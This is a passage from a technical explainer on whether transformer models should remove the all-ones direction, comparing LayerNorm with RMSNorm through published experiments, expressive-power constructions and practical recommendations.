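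Centring the output layer depends on softmax, not LayerNorm, so it is equally safe for RMSNorm models. It would change the predictions of a model that passes its logits through another non-linear function before the softmax. It also changes the logits, so anyone checking a converted model in step 5 should compare probabilities or leave the output layer uncentred until after the check.

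## Deciding whether a new model should remove the direction

The main difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm is whether the transformer's blocks can read the all-ones direction. Both rescale every vector to the same length, and the blocks' own biases can replace LayerNorm's bias. LayerNorm's centring removes the direction, which leaves the blocks one fewer dimension to read and takes a little extra computation. Centring may help training, but the evidence for this comes mostly from small models.

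### Experiments without centring

Zhang and Sennrich argued that centring does not reduce the variance of a network's hidden states or gradients. They compared RMSNorm with LayerNorm in several kinds of network. In the table, BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher scores are better.

| Task and network | Measure | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
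| Translation, recurrent (TensorFlow) | BLEU | 22.6 | 22.4 | 24.7% |
| Translation, recurrent (Theano) | BLEU | 22.3 | 22.5 | 34.0% |
| Translation, recurrent (PyTorch) | BLEU | 23.2 | 22.9 | 11.0% |
| Translation, transformer | BLEU | 26.6 | 26.8 | 6.9% |
| Matching captions to images | Right caption ranked first | 47.9% | 48.7% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10 images, convolutional | Test error | 10.49% | 8.83% | 20.5% |

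The translation scores come from a 2014 test set. On a 2017 set, the two transformers tied at 27.7. In a reading-comprehension test, the two normalisations reached similar error rates, and RMSNorm took 15.1% less time. RMSNorm did much better than LayerNorm only on CIFAR-10. But LayerNorm did worse there than no normalisation (8.96% error), so results from that network are weak evidence about transformers.

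The transformer result matters most for this decision. The model had a hidden size of 512 and trained for 300,000 steps. Zhang and Sennrich report the variation between runs for training times but not for translation scores, so a difference of 0.2 BLEU either way means little.

In the 7% to 64% range of time savings, the 64% comes from a variant that estimates the RMS from only 6.25% of the entries. Ordinary RMSNorm saved at most 41%, and in the transformer it saved 7%. Recurrent networks gain more because they normalise one position after another, so normalisation takes up more of their running time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the current saving on graphics processors at about 5% to 10%.

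Centring a model's weights instead of its activations can remove the direction with less computation, so speed alone is not a reason to leave it in. Guo and colleagues compare the work each method takes during training. The work of centring activations is proportional to the number of tokens in a batch, and the work of centring a writing matrix, done once per step, is proportional to its number of columns. A batch of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens has 65,536 tokens, and an MLP with 16,384 neurons has a down-projection with 16,384 columns, so centring the weights takes about a quarter of the work.

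Most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²*, while diffusion models often keep centring. Guo and colleagues list T5, Phi-3 and Qwen2 among the models that use RMSNorm, along with Mamba2, which is not a transformer. Very good models can therefore do without centring, but finding out how the same models would have turned out with it would take a second training run of each.

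### What small angles leave open

Gupta and colleagues recommend RMSNorm because, in most of the models they measured, centring has on average nothing to remove. This is a good argument that centring barely changes the typical vector in a finished model, but a much weaker argument that centring doesn't matter during training. Centring also changes the gradients, because LayerNorm deletes the all-ones part of the gradient that flows back into the stream at every step, however small the vector's own all-ones component is. Two models that start from the same weights therefore train differently under LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Both might end up with vectors at angles near 90° to the all-ones direction, and one might still predict text better.

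Gupta and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without centring, at sizes up to one billion parameters, but their paper reports the models' angles and not their losses. Comparing the final losses within each pair would show directly whether centring helped at those sizes.

### Exact averaging in attention

Brody and colleagues give a concrete reason why centring might help. An attention head scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's key with a query computed from the current token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If all the scores are equal, so are the weights, and the head computes a plain average over the tokens.

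Centring makes it easy for an attention head to give every key the same score. Brody and colleagues fold the head's weights into the query, so the keys are just the normalised vectors. Before LayerNorm applies its gain and bias, every key is at right angles to the all-ones vector, so a query along all-ones gives every key a score of zero. With a gain g, a query along 1/g has the same effect. The bias adds the same amount to every score, which softmax ignores.

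They tested this on finding the most common token in a sequence, a task that calls for an average. For the sequence a, a, b, b, b, c, c, equal attention gives b a total weight of 3/7, or 43%, while a and c get 29% each, so b has the most weight. If the score of each a were higher by 1, a would get 52% of the weight and b only 29%, and the head would favour the wrong answer.

Brody and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and d = 8 from ten random seeds with centring and ten without. Both versions learned the task, but the version without centring needed about three times as many steps. With centring, the queries turned towards the all-ones direction during training, as the explanation predicts.

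An average angle of 90° would not give an RMSNorm model this benefit, because exact averaging needs the component along all-ones to be zero for every key. If the keys have chance-level components along all-ones, those components have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. A query of length 1 along all-ones then produces scores with the same standard deviation, and a key one standard deviation above the average would get 2.7 times the weight of an average key.

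Still, the experiment is weak evidence about large models. A head can also attend equally to all tokens if its query is zero, whatever the normalisation. Centring only adds a line of other queries that have the same effect. Brody and colleagues found the effect of centring less evident in larger models, and suspect that a large hidden size gives training other ways to find an average. Their version without centring also isn't quite RMSNorm. As they describe it, it leaves the mean in the vector but still divides by the standard deviation.

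They also found that in a four-layer language model without rescaling, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer could never receive the highest score, because they lay inside the region spanned by the other keys. With rescaling, there were no such keys. RMSNorm also rescales, so this result supports Zhang and Sennrich's view that rescaling is what matters in LayerNorm.

### Direct comparisons of trained models

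Guo and colleagues found that in their deeper MLPs, which had residual connections, the activations' lengths were smaller with LayerNorm at every layer and nearly constant from layer to layer. But all their networks reached 100% training accuracy, so the steadier activations did not help them fit the training data.

Their other comparisons include a third option, RMSNorm with writing weights that the training code recentres at every step. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five seeds for news and three for images.

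| Task and model | Measure | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm, centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News), transformer | Accuracy | 85.21% ± 0.35 | 76.57% ± 1.77 | 85.12% ± 0.23 |
| ImageNet-100, Swin-Tiny | Accuracy | 57.27% | 57.08% | 57.77% |
| ImageNet-100, Swin-Tiny | Loss | 3.352 ± 0.015 | 3.350 ± 0.023 | 3.232 ± 0.043 |
| WikiText-103, GPT-3 architecture | Loss | 6.060 | 6.131 | 6.014 |
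| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3 Medium | Loss | 0.2553 | 0.2526 | 0.2430 |

The last column differs from LayerNorm only through dropout and chance, so the gap between LayerNorm and RMSNorm needs to be clearly larger than the gap between LayerNorm and the last column before it is much evidence about the effect of centring.

Only the news result is clear by this standard. LayerNorm beat RMSNorm by 8.6 percentage points, while the two centred versions differed by 0.1. RMSNorm was also less stable during training. However, all three versions used the same transformer settings, and RMSNorm might have done better with a different learning rate.

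On Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the losses with LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ by 0.002, well within the variation between seeds. They are also almost the same at a tenth of the learning rate. In fine-tuning, RMSNorm does better by 0.003, which is below the 0.012 threshold used to judge differences there. All three fine-tuned models started from a model trained with LayerNorm, so the fine-tuning experiment tests changing the normalization late, not training from scratch.

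The language-modelling result favours LayerNorm by 0.071, compared with a yardstick of 0.046, but the variation between seeds is not reported. The models' loss of about 6 is twice what GPT-2 Small reaches on web text, so they were still early in training. In a translation test on the Multi30K dataset, RMSNorm fell behind the other two after the first 100 of 1,000 epochs.

These results suggest that centring can help small transformers in some set-ups. None of them comes from a language model trained near today's scale.

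### What removal costs in expressive power

A block behind LayerNorm receives d − 1 dimensions instead of d, a loss of 0.024% at d = 4096. This affects only information stored along the all-ones direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that a feature with any other fixed direction still has a fixed direction after LayerNorm, although it loses its all-ones part. If the feature's cosine with all-ones is 0.5, for example, centring shortens it by 13%.

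A network can avoid the loss by storing a value together with its negative. LayerNorm turns (3, 3, 3, 3) into zeros, but the vector

(3, 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, −3, −3)

already has a mean of zero, so centring leaves it alone. Rescaling then gives (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), exactly as RMSNorm would.

Theorists use this trick to keep LayerNorm from complicating their proofs. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) doubles the hidden size and fills the second half with the negative of the first. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses four entries for each value:

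- 0 becomes (1, −1, 1, −1)
- 1 becomes (1, 1, −1, −1)
- −1 becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1).

Every entry is now 1 or −1 and each group sums to zero, so the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and LayerNorm changes nothing. Averaging the first two entries recovers the original value. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) still uses this construction.

A LayerNorm transformer with hidden size d + 1 can compute anything that an RMSNorm transformer with hidden size d can, so doubling the width is convenient for a proof but not necessary. In a space with d + 1 dimensions, the vectors whose entries sum to zero form a d-dimensional subspace, and a model can hold its original d numbers along d perpendicular axes in that subspace. Every vector then has a mean of zero and keeps its length, so LayerNorm does what RMSNorm did in the smaller model, apart from a constant factor, which the reading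 weights can absorb, and a tiny change in the effect of ε.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, found the same difference of one in a simpler setting. They start with an MLP with one hidden layer and no normalisation, then insert a normalisation layer next to the activation function. For ReLU and many other activation functions, adding one neuron is enough to reproduce the original network as closely as desired with RMSNorm, and adding two is enough with LayerNorm. They also prove that adding fewer is not enough in the worst case.

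The added entries make the normalisation scale almost constant. Take the running example (4, 1, −1, 2), whose entries sum to 6, and a large number M = 100. The construction for LayerNorm appends −6/2 + 100 = 97 and −6/2 − 100 = −103, which gives

(4, 1, −1, 2, 97, −103).

The entries now sum to zero, so centring does nothing. The two large entries account for nearly all of the length, so LayerNorm divides by almost the same number whatever the first four entries are. Multiplying by a fixed factor afterwards gives back (3.996, 0.999, −0.999, 1.998), which is within 0.1% of the original and still has its mean of 1.5. A larger M makes the error smaller. RMSNorm needs only one large entry, because it does not centre.

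When normalisation follows a bounded activation function such as tanh, the constructions instead add r neurons for RMSNorm and 2r for LayerNorm, and the error shrinks as r grows. Whether LayerNorm needs twice as many is an open question. The proofs don't cover residual connections, stacked normalisation layers or rounding, and rounding could matter because the method depends on very large entries.

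### Why this direction and not a learned one

Brody and colleagues end by asking why the keys should be orthogonal to the all-ones vector and not to a learned vector that differs between layers. Gupta and colleagues point out that the original LayerNorm paper gives no reason for subtracting the mean.

The sign-flip argument suggests that it hardly matters which direction a normalisation layer removes. Suppose the layer removed (1, −1, 1, ..., −1), or any other fixed pattern of signs, instead of all-ones. Flipping the signs of the coordinates where the pattern is negative, throughout the model, turns this layer into LayerNorm. The two models should therefore train equally well on average, as long as nothing else in the model has fixed signs. With plain gradient descent and one gain shared by all entries, the same holds for every fixed direction, because a rotation can replace the sign flips.

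Removing a learned direction could have a different effect from removing the all-ones direction. A block can already ignore any direction by learning reading weights that don't respond to it, but it cannot stop that direction from affecting the scale by which normalisation divides. Removing a learned direction before rescaling would prevent that effect. In a model with a large average activation, for example, the learned direction might come to match that vector's direction, and removing it would shorten the activations far more than centring does. Whether this would improve the model is unknown.

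LayerNorm always deletes the all-ones component before rescaling, and the learned gain does not change that. The gain does change which direction is missing from LayerNorm's output, as Shirodkar's *Dead Directions* (2026) also derives.

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes a different direction during training. Gupta and colleagues measured angles to two random vectors but did not remove either. *Bug or Feature²* tests a normalisation layer that subtracts a chosen percentile instead of the mean. When the percentile comes from a single vector's entries, subtracting it still moves the vector along the all-ones direction, but by a different distance.

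The experiment would need four versions of one model, each trained with several seeds. One would use RMSNorm alone, and the other three would remove a direction before RMSNorm: the all-ones direction, a random pattern of signs, or a learned direction. The first two removals should give the same loss, apart from random variation, so comparing them would check the code. If both beat plain RMSNorm, the benefit would come from removing a fixed direction and not from anything special about the mean.

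### Choosing for a particular model

For a large language model, RMSNorm is the sensible default. It is slightly faster, and no published comparison at that scale shows that centring improves the result.

For a small transformer, the news-classification result is reason enough to try both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. A fair trial would tune the learning rate separately for each and use at least five seeds. If LayerNorm performs better, recentring the weights that write to the residual stream during training gives the same benefit at close to RMSNorm's speed, provided the model doesn't use dropout. With dropout, the recentred version needs a separate trial.
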